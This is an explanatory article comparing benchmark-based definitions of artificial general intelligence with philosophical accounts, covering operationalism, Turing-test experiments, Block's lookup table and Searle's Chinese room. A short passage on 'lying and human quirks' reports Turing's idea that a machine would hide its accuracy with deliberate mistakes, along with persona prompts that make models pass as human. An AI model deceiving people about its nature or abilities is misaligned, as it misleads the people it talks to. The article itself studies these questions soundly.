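# Definitions of artificial general intelligence: benchmark pass marks compared with philosophical accounts of human-level thought

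## What it means to define AGI by a test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could do roughly the whole range of intellectual work people do. Several AI companies, together worth more than a trillion dollars, say they are racing to build it. Yet the term still has no settled meaning, as Fortune (2026) reported in March, and some computer scientists avoid it because they think it is undefined and unmeasurable. People who try to define AGI mostly take one of two approaches. Engineers and forecasters tend to name a test and a score, while philosophers and some cognitive scientists ask what a system would have to be, or how it would have to work inside, to have a mind as general as a human one.

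### Where the term came from

*Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, seems to contain the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence". It warned that this technology and self-replicating factories could start a runaway arms race. Gubrud defined the term as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can do the work in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. He added that they need not be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in jobs like running a mine or planning a battle. The definition suits the paper's purpose, since someone worried about a fully automated army has little reason to care whether it is conscious.

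The term spread only after somebody else came up with it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI". He thought that too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel heard about the 1997 paper some years afterwards. He dates the book to 2005, while according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* he popularised the term in 2007. Companies such as OpenAI took it up in the 2010s, at first as shorthand for machine intelligence that would rival and then surpass human intelligence. According to the AI Now Institute's critical account, *The AGI Mythology*, they later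 used it as a marketing device.

People already spoke of "human-level AI", and the futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI". Goertzel disliked "strong AI" because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a rude name for Deep Blue, a very strong chess player, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines that behave as if they had minds really have them. "AGI" was meant to mark a contrast with systems that are good at one thing, such as playing chess, forecasting or driving a car. Goertzel also liked the echo of the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure, so the name was linked to testing from the start. He admitted that no real system would ever be totally general.

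### A driving test and the ability to drive

A driving test illustrates most of the vocabulary of AI testing. The examiner has a fixed list of manoeuvres and a rule for counting faults. Similarly, a *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The candidate passes with, say, fifteen faults or fewer, and that figure is the *threshold*, or pass mark. Suppose the licensing office chose it by testing two hundred licensed drivers and setting the mark near their average. Their score is the *human baseline*, and it depends on who they were and how they took the test. Taxi drivers in their own cars would have produced a stricter mark than people driving a hired van after ten years without driving. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) finds that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks"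 similarly leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what help and effort the humans were allowed. The verdict largely depends on those choices.

A driving test is meant to tell the licensing office whether a candidate can drive in varied conditions, such as at night, on ice, in an unfamiliar town or with noisy passengers. An examiner can't observe all of that in forty minutes. Psychologists call an ability or trait that a test is meant to measure but cannot observe directly a *construct*. *Construct validity* is how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. For a driving test, the evidence might be the accident records of people who passed. It might also show that the score is a poor measure, since a learner who has practised only the test route can pass without a fault and still be unable to drive on other streets.

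In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests* (1922), the journalist Walter Lippmann criticized the intelligence tests of his day by imagining a committee ordered to devise athletic tests. The tests had to take no more than an hour, suit large numbers of men at once, and measure the true athletic capacity of all men anywhere for their whole careers. He wrote that this was a large order, but no larger than what many intelligence tests pretended to do.

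### The ability, the evidence and the licence

People arguing about AGI often confuse what AGI is, what would count as evidence of it, and what people agree to call AGI for some purpose. Nobody confuses the equivalents in driving, because the ability to drive, the test result and the licence each have their own name. Someone can still drive just as well after their licence expires, or hold a valid licence after losing their sight.

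A test for AGI can be a sensible convention even if it doesn't reveal what general intelligence is. If a contract or law takes effect when AGI arrives, it needs a trigger, and the people drafting it may choose a test much as a country chooses seventeen as the driving age. A test can also be useful for one purpose and bad for another. Lippmann was scathing about the larger claims for intelligence testing, but in *The Abuse of the Tests* (1922) he granted that the tests might help considerably in sorting children into school classes. To do that, they only have to sort better than the existing system, whether or not they measure intelligence.

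The trouble starts when someone presents a convention as a finding. Aguilera Briones argues that most definitions of AGI read like descriptions but are stipulations, or decisions about how to use a word. He also points out that whoever sets the threshold decides when people can say AGI has arrived, which affects company valuations and can trigger or delay regulation. It is fair to ask whom a stipulation serves, but asking whether it is true is a category mistake, at least until somebody uses it to support a claim about what the machine can do.

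### When the test is the definition

An *operational definition* says what a term means by naming the procedure used to detect or measure it. The classic statement of this idea is by the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), his laboratory reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had achieved before, and every existing gauge broke down at those pressures. This gave him a practical reason to ask what "pressure" meant in that range.

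Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, developed the idea using length as an example. To measure a house lot, someone lays a rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod up to the mark, and counts how many times it fits. Bridgman held that these operations fix the concept of length, because "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, a term with no corresponding operations is meaningless, and he thought Newton's absolute time was such a term. Two different procedures also define two different concepts. Nobody can lay a rod to the moon, so astronomers time a beam of light instead, and strictly speaking that "length" should have its own name. Bridgman accepted a single name only as a practical convenience, provided both procedures gave the same numbers wherever both could be carried out.

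This rule poses a problem for AGI, which has several competing measures. Google DeepMind's scheme grades how well a system performs and over how wide a range of tasks. A group of thirty-three authors has proposed a battery of tests based on a psychological theory of human abilities. The AI researcher François Chollet measures how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Aguilera Briones argues that these are three different quantities rather than three estimates of one, and they disagree even where they overlap. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. There was too little data to judge it by the family based on economic effects, and the other three did not support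 it. He chose and scored the definitions alone, and the systems have improved since, so the individual results carry little weight today. The disagreement between the definitions is harder to dismiss, because they count different things as the achievement.

Agreement between two tests would not prove that they measure the same thing. The commentary *Operationism again* gives a counterexample in which a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly both read 37. The match means nothing without some idea of what the two instruments are supposed to have in common.

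Psychology had its own version of the doctrine before Bridgman published his. The US Army tested its recruits during the First World War, and according to History Matters, a site on American history, Lippmann contributed six essays to the public quarrel that followed. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring began *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* with what the testers had observed. People's scores differ widely, the same person's score changes little on a second try, and different tests put people in roughly the same order. He concluded that measurable intelligence must at the start mean the capacity to do well in an intelligence test: "Intelligence is what the tests test." Boring proposed this definition modestly, though the line sounds dogmatic on its own. He called the definition narrow, wished that psychologists had chosen a more technical word, and offered it only until further observation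 allowed them to extend it.

Boring had reason to regret the word "intelligence." The army results put the average American "mental age" at about fourteen, and people exclaimed that they were a nation of fourteen-year-olds. Boring replied that only intelligence as the tests test it stops growing at about that age, while skill and knowledge presumably keep accumulating throughout adult life. Some competent army surgeons had scored low, and nobody doubted their value to the army. The public had read the everyday meaning of "intelligence" into a narrow technical result, which is easy to do when both have the same name.

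Boring did not fully keep to his own definition. He explained that every test in a battery draws partly on a special ability, such as arithmetic, and partly on a "common factor". When testers add up the scores, the special abilities are supposed to cancel out. If they don't, the total is an inaccurate measure of the common factor. By this point in the article, Boring is again treating the test as evidence of something underlying it.

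The shift from using a test as evidence to using it as a definition matters because the test can then no longer be wrong about who has the ability. Suppose a learner driver memorises the test route, passes on Friday and drives into a ditch on Monday. If the test was evidence of her ability, the crash shows that it misled the examiner. But if "able to drive" simply means "has passed this test", she is still able to drive, and no later crash can count against that. The examiner may have miscounted her faults, but that would be a mistake in applying the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Donald Gillies made this point against the extreme form of Bridgman's view. He argued that if the method of measurement exhausts the concept, the method is automatically valid and there is no point in asking whether it is.

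If AGI is defined as passing a particular test, a pass shows only that the system passed. Anyone who concludes that it can also run a laboratory or replace an accountant is using the ordinary meaning of "general intelligence" and needs evidence for that further claim.

Few people have defended the extreme form for long. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his famous sentence went too far when taken out of context, and the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, in *The Operational Analysis of Psychological Terms*, wrote that it "cannot be taken literally". Psychologists kept using operational definitions, but less strictly. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, defined hunger as the time since the last feeding because he needed something he could control in an experiment, though he never denied that hunger is a feeling. Psychologists in the 1950s came to treat definitions like his as provisional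 tools, and Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote their 1955 paper on construct validity in this setting.

A benchmark definition of AGI is respectable when treated as a provisional tool. It commits its author in advance to what will count as AGI, and it lets people who disagree about nearly everything else check the same result. Unlike the extreme version, which defines AGI as nothing more than passing the test, it can be criticized if the benchmark fails to measure what it is meant to measure.

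### Two families of definition

A *behavioural definition* looks only at what a system does. Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 is the best-known ancestor, and Gubrud's definition mostly belongs here, apart from the clause about matching the brain's complexity and speed. So does the formula of Legg and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, for whom intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Other authors ask for human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, which Bennett (2025) calls intuitive but anthropocentric and hard to quantify. None of these names an actual test, so a behavioural definition need not be an operational one. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, put the bare idea into a formula:

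$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is the score of model $M$ on task $t$, between 0 and 1, and $Q$ is a probability distribution that fixes how much each task counts. Generality is then the average score over all the tasks, with no hidden quantity called intelligence behind it. The choice of $Q$ matters a great deal because a different mix of tasks can reverse the order of two systems. The average also hides which tasks a system fails. Dhar and colleagues note that one system may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest, with the same mean, so they add a measure of how success falls as difficulty rises. The approach is appealing because it ignores what a machine is made of and considers only what an employer or a government can observe.

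A *process definition* also requires the behaviour to come from a certain kind of process inside the system. Imagine a car that completes a test route faultlessly by following a cable buried under the road. Hardly anyone would say that it can drive. A defender of behavioural definitions can reply that testing the car on another street would reveal the problem, and a better test does answer many objections to AI tests. But on the process view, the car still would not be driving even if there were cables under every road in the world and it never gave itself away. Likewise, on this view, a machine could match people on every task without thinking or understanding anything. Anyone who holds this view needs to explain which inner process matters and how anyone could tell that it is there. Dhar and colleagues describe a closely related view called realism, which holds that intelligence is a real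 property that underlies wide-ranging performance and explains it. They reject realism because they think such a property adds nothing to what the pattern of scores already contains.

People who define AGI by a benchmark score and people who define it by a philosophical account of human-level thought both test machines, but they interpret the results differently. The first group counts a good result as an example of what they mean by AGI. To the second, it is at best evidence of AGI, since something else could have produced the same result.

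## The imitation test as the first operational definition

On the first page of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) declined to define "machine" or "think". He argued that if ordinary usage settled what the words mean, we would have to find out whether machines think by opinion poll, which is absurd. He instead replaced the question of whether machines can think with one about a guessing game. The game became the best-known test for human-level AI, though Turing claimed less for it than people often suppose.

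### The game and what Turing claimed for it

The game starts with a man and a woman out of sight of an interrogator, who has to work out which is which using only typed messages. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing's new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Later in the paper the other player is a man, and most people who have run the test since have asked judges to tell a machine from a human.

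The players type their answers so that looks and voices don't affect the contest, and the questions can be about almost anything. Copeland (2004) notes in *The Essential Turing* that the test first appeared in a restricted form in an earlier Turing paper. That version involved only chess. In the 1950 version, the interrogator also asks for a sonnet and for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The imagined player thinks for half a minute and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low.

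Turing considered the objection that the game is unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would be given away by his slow arithmetic, and a machine that thinks in its own way might likewise fail to pass for a man. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if some machine plays well anyway. So a pass counts in favour of thinking but a failure settles very little, whereas a strict operational definition of Bridgman's sort would also count a failure as not thinking. Turing sounds closest to Bridgman when he calls the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he admits that he can't abandon it altogether, since people will disagree about whether the game is a fair substitute for it.

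The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accuses Turing of starting on an equivocation, because Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with one about what they can do, whereas thinking is an internal state. Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, had already argued in 1949 that to count as thinking, a machine would have to write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that anyone else thinks. Examiners, he noted, use oral exams to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it by rote, and he doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could defend its sonnet line by line. Philosophers later answered with imaginary systems that converse perfectly but understand nothing, such as a giant lookup table of replies or a man following rules in a "Chinese room".

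### Thirty per cent after five minutes

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about $10^9$ bits (some 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. People often restate this as "fooling 30 per cent of the judges" and treat it as the pass mark.

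Turing's 30 per cent figure was a prediction about roughly the year 2000, and *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI imitations of particular people, also separates it from the test's criterion. The criterion contains no number. It compares the machine with the man whose part it takes, so somebody would have to run the man-and-woman game first to find the human baseline. Suppose interrogators get that game wrong 45 times in a hundred. A machine that fools them 30 times in a hundred would fulfil the prediction but fall well short of the criterion. An interrogator who tossed a coin would be wrong half the time, so interrogators who are wrong only 30 per cent of the time are still identifying the machine fairly reliably.

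Turing evidently thought the unrestricted test was much harder than this. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he predicted in 1952 that a machine would need at least another hundred years to pass it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes whether the forecast came true from whether a machine that fulfilled it would be thinking. The forecast had failed by 2000, when judges still easily detected the programs entered for the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest. Machines have since far exceeded the 30 per cent figure, but that does not settle whether they think.

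### What counts as passing

Researchers have had to choose their own pass mark, and the choice can decide the result. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public online version in which each judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. With its best prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games, while real people did so in only 66 per cent. GPT-4 therefore easily exceeded the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast, but fell just short of 50 per cent and well short of the human baseline.

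Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen later ran an experiment closer to Turing's design, published in 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was human. The judges were American students and paid online participants. Some of the models received a "persona", a prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real human in 73 per cent of its games, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 with the same prompt in 56 per cent. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36 per cent. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions, won 23 per cent, and GPT-4o without a persona won 21 per cent.

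The 73 per cent win rate is odd if the test measures likeness to humans. A perfect imitation would win half its games, because the judge could only guess. To win more than that, a machine has to fit the judges' idea of a human better than actual humans do, so the score partly reflects a mistake in that idea.

The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), reports that three suitably prompted systems had pass rates of at least 50 per cent. Some conversations lasted fifteen minutes, according to Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the five-minute limit.

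In a newer replication that departed further from the original conditions, *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran the test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the machine to fail because models are trained on far less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They supplied no persona and asked the model to write its own prompt from the description of the experiment that human participants received, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. In 36 games, 17 judges identified the human correctly, 16 picked the machine and 3 were undecided.

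This answers Bergen's remark about the earlier study that the models could appear human-like but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so. ChatGPT 5.2 seems to have worked it out on its own.

The Finnish pass mark was lenient, though. The machine passed if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. If all 36 judges had reached a decision, about 24 would have had to be right for the machine to fail. Such a rule is awkward because it makes a small experiment easier to pass than a large one.

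### Length, expertise and effort

The length of a test is a poor measure of how thoroughly a judge questioned the machine. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, rather than five, but the judges asked a median of five questions each. Extra material doesn't necessarily help a judge either. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people correctly distinguished real group discussions from AI-generated ones 61 per cent of the time, and the discussion's length had no significant overall effect.

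Judges' knowledge seems to matter more. In the 2023 experiment, participants who knew more about language models and had played more games were better at detecting the models. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model handled the slang and the facts well but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training, a weakness that a judge who had never climbed would probably have missed.

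Judges also rely on misleading cues. The Finnish judges often went by language, especially colloquial wording, and were wrong more often than right when they did. One justified a choice by pointing to a missing comma and the Finnish equivalent of "gonna". Questions that probed the known weaknesses of language models worked better, but judges relied on them in only 24 of the 178 rounds.

The forecaster Matthew Barnett tried to fix these settings in advance. His question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), depends on three conditions:

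- The test is *long* if the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- It is *informed* if all the judges, and all the human players (the "confederates"), have an expert understanding of current AI and of how it fails.
- It is *adversarial* if the judges make a good-faith effort to unmask the machine and the confederates make a good-faith effort to show that they are human.

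The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20 per cent of the confederates.

| Version | Length | Judges | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's criterion | Not stated | Not stated | Interrogators go wrong as often as with a man in the machine's place |
| Turing's forecast | 5 minutes | Average interrogators | Interrogators are right at most 70% of the time |
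| Jones and Bergen, three-party | 5 or 15 minutes | Students and online participants | Judges pick the machine at least half the time |
| Segersven and Henttonen | 30 to 100 minutes, about 5 questions | Finnish volunteers | Judges do no better than chance, statistically |
| Barnett | At least 2 hours | AI experts | Half the judges rate it above a fifth of the humans |

The same chatbot could pass one imitation test and fail another. Suppose that in the first test, a hundred volunteers each talk to the chatbot and to a stranger for five minutes, mostly about their weekends. The chatbot passes because 73 of them pick it as the human. In the second, ten AI researchers each spend two hours questioning the chatbot and five of their colleagues. One judge teaches all six players an invented card game and changes a rule an hour later. The colleagues adapt, but the chatbot keeps playing by the old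 rule. Seven judges rate it the least human of the six, and three rate it above at least one colleague. It fails because Barnett's rule requires five judges to rate it above at least one colleague. The chatbot's mistake is invented, and a current model might not make it.

Barnett's pass mark is the lenient part of the test. If nobody could tell the machine from the five confederates, about one judge in six would still rank it last by chance, and the rule allows half of them to do so. Nearly all of the difficulty comes from the two-hour length and the use of experts. The number of confederates also matters. With only one, "at least 20 per cent" of them means that one person, so half the judges have to rank the machine above an expert human.

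Forecasters on Metaculus have given median dates of December 2028 and May 2029 for the first pass. With the December median, they gave a one-in-four chance of a pass before late May 2026 and a one-in-four chance of no pass until after mid-August 2033.

### Dennett's defence

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of the test in *Can Machines Think?* (2004), an essay first published in 1985. He thought Turing meant the test as a "philosophical conversation-stopper", demanding enough to satisfy any reasonable sceptic. In Dennett's view, philosophers had defeated that purpose by arguing endlessly about imaginary counterexamples.

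Dennett compared the imitation test to a quick test of whether a city is great. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. These things don't make a city great, but a city that can offer them all without preparing for the test almost certainly has a great deal else. A small town could pass without being great if it hired some musicians and a cook and borrowed a painting. Passing Dennett's test is evidence that a city is great, much as passing a driving test is evidence that someone can drive, but it is silly to treat the test as a definition.

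On this view, conversation is good evidence because it draws on so much else. According to a 2010 review of Dennett's essays, *Daniel Dennett, Brainchildren*, a machine would need experience of the world, some humour, a grasp of why somebody is asking, and countless other abilities that people use without noticing in order to sound intelligent. The test only works if the questioning is unrestricted. Firschein (1986), in *Turing Tests*, reported Dennett's conclusion that the test is "plenty strong if well used" and that weakened versions were everywhere.

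GPT-4.5's 73 per cent is a challenge to this defence. The judges could ask about anything, so the range of topics wasn't the problem. A defender can reply that the judges didn't use the test well, and the evidence on what judges attend to mostly supports that. But if defenders take every pass as evidence that the judges were too soft, no machine can ever pass, and the test is no longer a test. Barnett's conditions avoid this problem because they set out beforehand what using the test well would involve.

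### Lying and human quirks

Turing's wrong sum may have been deliberate. Later in the paper, he considers the objection that an interrogator could unmask the machine by its "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes to hide that accuracy. Jones told Neuroscience News that "the Turing test is a game about lying for the models."

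Gonçalves (2025) argues in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* that the criticism that the test encourages people to build deceptive machines comes largely from Joseph Weizenbaum, ELIZA's creator, who reinterpreted the test, and that a close reading of the 1950 paper does not support it. He may be right about what Turing was trying to encourage, but under Turing's own rules the machine takes the part of the player whose job is to make the interrogator identify the players wrongly.

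The persona results are the best evidence that the score depends heavily on manner. GPT-4.5 gained 37 percentage points from a prompt about how to behave, and the prompt is unlikely to have made it that much more intelligent. ELIZA, a 1960s pattern-matcher, did about as well as GPT-4o, which is equally strong evidence that winning these games does not measure intelligence. In the 2023 experiment, too, judges said they had decided mainly on linguistic style and on social and emotional traits.

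Tougher questioning might not fix this. The psychologist Robert French argues that a rigorous enough interrogation could expose anything that had not experienced the world as humans do, however intelligent it was. This goes further than Turing, who accepted from the start that a thinking machine might fail his game. In *Peeking Behind the Screen*, French compares the test to one that counts people as strong if they can lift a 5,000-pound rock. Anyone who lifted it would be strong, but no human ever will, so the test is useless for finding strong people.

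Lax judges pass machines that have only learned to sound human, and skilled judges may fail intelligent machines for being unlike people. The oral exam that Turing mentioned in his reply to Jefferson avoids some of these errors because the candidate doesn't have to impersonate anyone. The examiner can know that the candidate is a machine and still ask it to defend its sonnet.

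## Thinking and understanding: definitions that look inside the system

Even in an oral exam, the examiner can judge a machine only by its answers. People who favour a process definition think answers alone are not enough, but they disagree about what has to happen inside the machine.

"Intelligence" in this debate means being able to think or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than somebody else. It is also different from consciousness, which is the capacity to feel or experience anything. An animal might feel pain without being able to follow an argument, and perhaps a machine could follow arguments without feeling anything.

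### Same answers or same process

Suppose two pupils get every question on the seven times table right. One has memorised the table and the other adds up sevens in her head. The pupils are *weakly equivalent* because they give the same output for every input, but they are not *strongly equivalent* because they reach those outputs by different kinds of process.

These terms were in use by the time of Rosenberg and Mackintosh's *Strong, Weak, and Functional Equivalence in Machine Simulation* (1974). The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used the distinction to say what a computer model of the mind has to match. In *Computation and cognition* (1980), he described both people and computers as physical systems whose behaviour follows rules that act on symbolic representations. If that is what cognition is, a faithful model has to run the same program as the mind. An archived academic discussion,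 *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, explains that the program must therefore match exactly, while the details of the hardware are irrelevant.

To compare two programs, we break each process into simpler steps until only the operations built into the system remain. Cognitive psychologists call these operations the system's "architecture", according to the textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*. Outsiders can sometimes infer the steps from how long a person takes or how they say they did the task. The pupil who adds sevens should take longer over 7 × 9 than over 7 × 2, while the one who memorised the table should take about the same time over both. But *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that neither timings nor verbal reports can decide between rival computational models unless each type of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state.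 If so, nobody could establish that a machine is strongly equivalent to a person without studying brains.

"Human-equivalent cognition" could mean that a machine gives the same answers as a human, or that it reaches those answers the same way. A human-level benchmark score requires less than either, because a system can match a human's total by getting different questions right.

Strong equivalence to humans is too strict as a definition of intelligence, though. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines Martians whose behaviour is indistinguishable from ours. Psychologists from both planets then find that the mechanisms underlying Martian behaviour are very different from those underlying ours. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians had never been intelligent.

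### Block's lookup table

Block thinks that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it, a view he calls *psychologism*. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all.

He begins by improving the behavioural definition he means to attack. A definition that mentions a judge depends on how gullible judges are, so he replaces the judge's verdict with the requirement that the replies be "sensible", and grants for the sake of argument that somebody could define this without already assuming what intelligence is. He also asks only for the *capacity* to reply sensibly, because somebody who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid still has that. His argument against the improved definition has four premises and a conclusion:

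1. If the behavioural definition is right, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anybody types is intelligent.
2. A typist can produce only a finite number of different strings in an hour, so somebody could in principle list every hour-long conversation in which one party replies sensibly throughout.
3. A machine that stores this list and looks up its replies has the capacity to reply sensibly for an hour.
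4. That machine is not intelligent.
5. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and how a system produces its behaviour matters.

Block's machine is very simple. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the interrogator replies, it keeps only the conversations that match everything said so far and picks again. Block suggests that the programmers might write the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. A longer test would need a longer list. He also argues that a similar list could control a robot, since an intelligent being could have senses that register only finitely many different inputs in a given time.

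Most of the dispute is about premise 4. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun for that conversation and typed it in. He compares the machine to a man who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we learn his method, we stop taking the games as evidence that he is a genius.

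The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) disputes this premise in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. He imagines that researchers write a program that models a human mind, and that an automatic procedure then converts it into a table by working out every reply in advance. Any puns in the table would be ones that no programmer had thought of. McDermott argues that the table would be an optimised version of the original program, so anyone who credits the program with mental states should credit the table with them too.

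Block partly answers this in a footnote, where he says that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident, because its processing is extremely simple. That makes the chess story less helpful to him, since a machine produced by accident copies nobody's intelligence. The remaining disagreement is over whether a system thinks if all the work was finished before the conversation began. A printed table of logarithms doesn't calculate anything when someone looks up a number, which favours Block, but McDermott has shown that Block needs more than the comparison with a toaster to support his verdict.

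### A table too large for the universe

Block estimated the size of the list, starting from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block guessed that $10^{15}$ of them make sense and that an hour's test would take about a hundred sentences, which gives $10^{1500}$ possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

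McDermott's estimate is much larger. He lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mainly words from a list of the 10,000 most common. This allows about $3.3 \times 10^{367}$ different opening remarks. With fifty exchanges in an hour, the table would need roughly $10^{18,350}$ entries. McDermott gives $10^{17,500}$, which seems to be a slip, but either number far exceeds the number of Planck volumes in the observable universe, about $2 \times 10^{185}$. A Planck volume is a cube whose sides are one Planck length, the tiny unit of length used in quantum gravity.

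The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long a conversation the largest possible table could cover. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries five bits of information, which makes 16.7 bits a second. There are then about $2^{16.7t}$ possible conversations of $t$ seconds, and a store of $C$ bits runs out when

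$$t = \frac{\log_2 C}{16.7}$$

If the store filled the universe and held one bit in every Planck volume, it could cover a conversation of about 37 seconds. Doubling the store would add only 0.06 seconds. Allowing for the time signals take to cross such a large store reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A ball one mile in radius, holding a terabit in every cubic centimetre, could cover 5.6 seconds. At Shieber's rate, an hour's talk carries 60,000 bits, so there are about $10^{18,062}$ possible hour-long conversations. In a blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber writes that a test lasting only a few seconds "is no Turing Test at all".

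Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. The behavioural definition was meant as an account of what intelligence is, so one conceivable exception refutes it. He adds that physics might allow infinitely divisible matter somewhere, so that the tapes could fit in a space the size of a head. His argument doesn't need this second point, which seems a bit desperate.

Block's table is a good objection to defining intelligence by conversation, but not to treating conversation as evidence of intelligence. Suppose a licensing office defines a competent driver as anyone who always arrives unharmed. An imaginary driver whose guardian angel grabs the wheel in every emergency is enough to refute the definition, but the office can still treat years of safe driving as evidence of competence. McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot make a similar point. They read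 Turing as claiming only that whatever plays his game well does in fact think, so a machine that could never exist is no counterexample. Shieber argues in a shorter article that a Turing test can reveal the inner conditions its critics demand, if we accept slightly less than logical proof.

Shieber's figures also rule out the suspicion that an existing chatbot is an exhaustive table, provided it can talk sensibly for fifteen minutes about whatever its users bring up. It might still rely on a smaller store of replies and some tricks, and Block speculates that such a hybrid could do about as well as an ordinary person who gets bored and rambles. McDermott answers that nobody has proposed tricks that would shrink the table nearly enough, short of solving the hard problems of AI research.

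Dennett responded to Block by amending the definition so that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. This excludes the table, but as Block points out, it does so by putting a condition on what happens inside the system, which is what psychologism requires.

### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that no program is enough for understanding, even one far less crude than the program in Block's machine. He was arguing against a view he called *strong AI*, which holds that a computer running the right program literally understands things, and that the program also explains how people understand them. He had no objection to *weak AI*, the view that computers are powerful tools for studying the mind. He did not use either term to describe how capable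 a machine is.

Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. A reader who is asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, though the story doesn't include this detail. Schank's program could answer questions like this because it contained general information about restaurants.

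Searle imagines doing the program's job by hand. He knows no Chinese, and he sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass some back. He doesn't know that the incoming symbols are a story and questions about it, or that he is sending out answers as good as a native speaker's. If the same people give him a story in English, he also answers well, but in that case he knows what the words mean. He concludes that following the program gave him no understanding of Chinese, and that a computer running it would have none either. The computer would have "a syntax but no semantics", that is, rules for arranging symbols but nothing that gives them meaning.

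Searle's argument applies to any program, including whatever program a Chinese speaker's mind might run. So if he is right, even strong equivalence in Pylyshyn's sense doesn't guarantee understanding. Harnad (2005) credits the thought experiment with undermining Pylyshyn's hope that cognition could be all computation.

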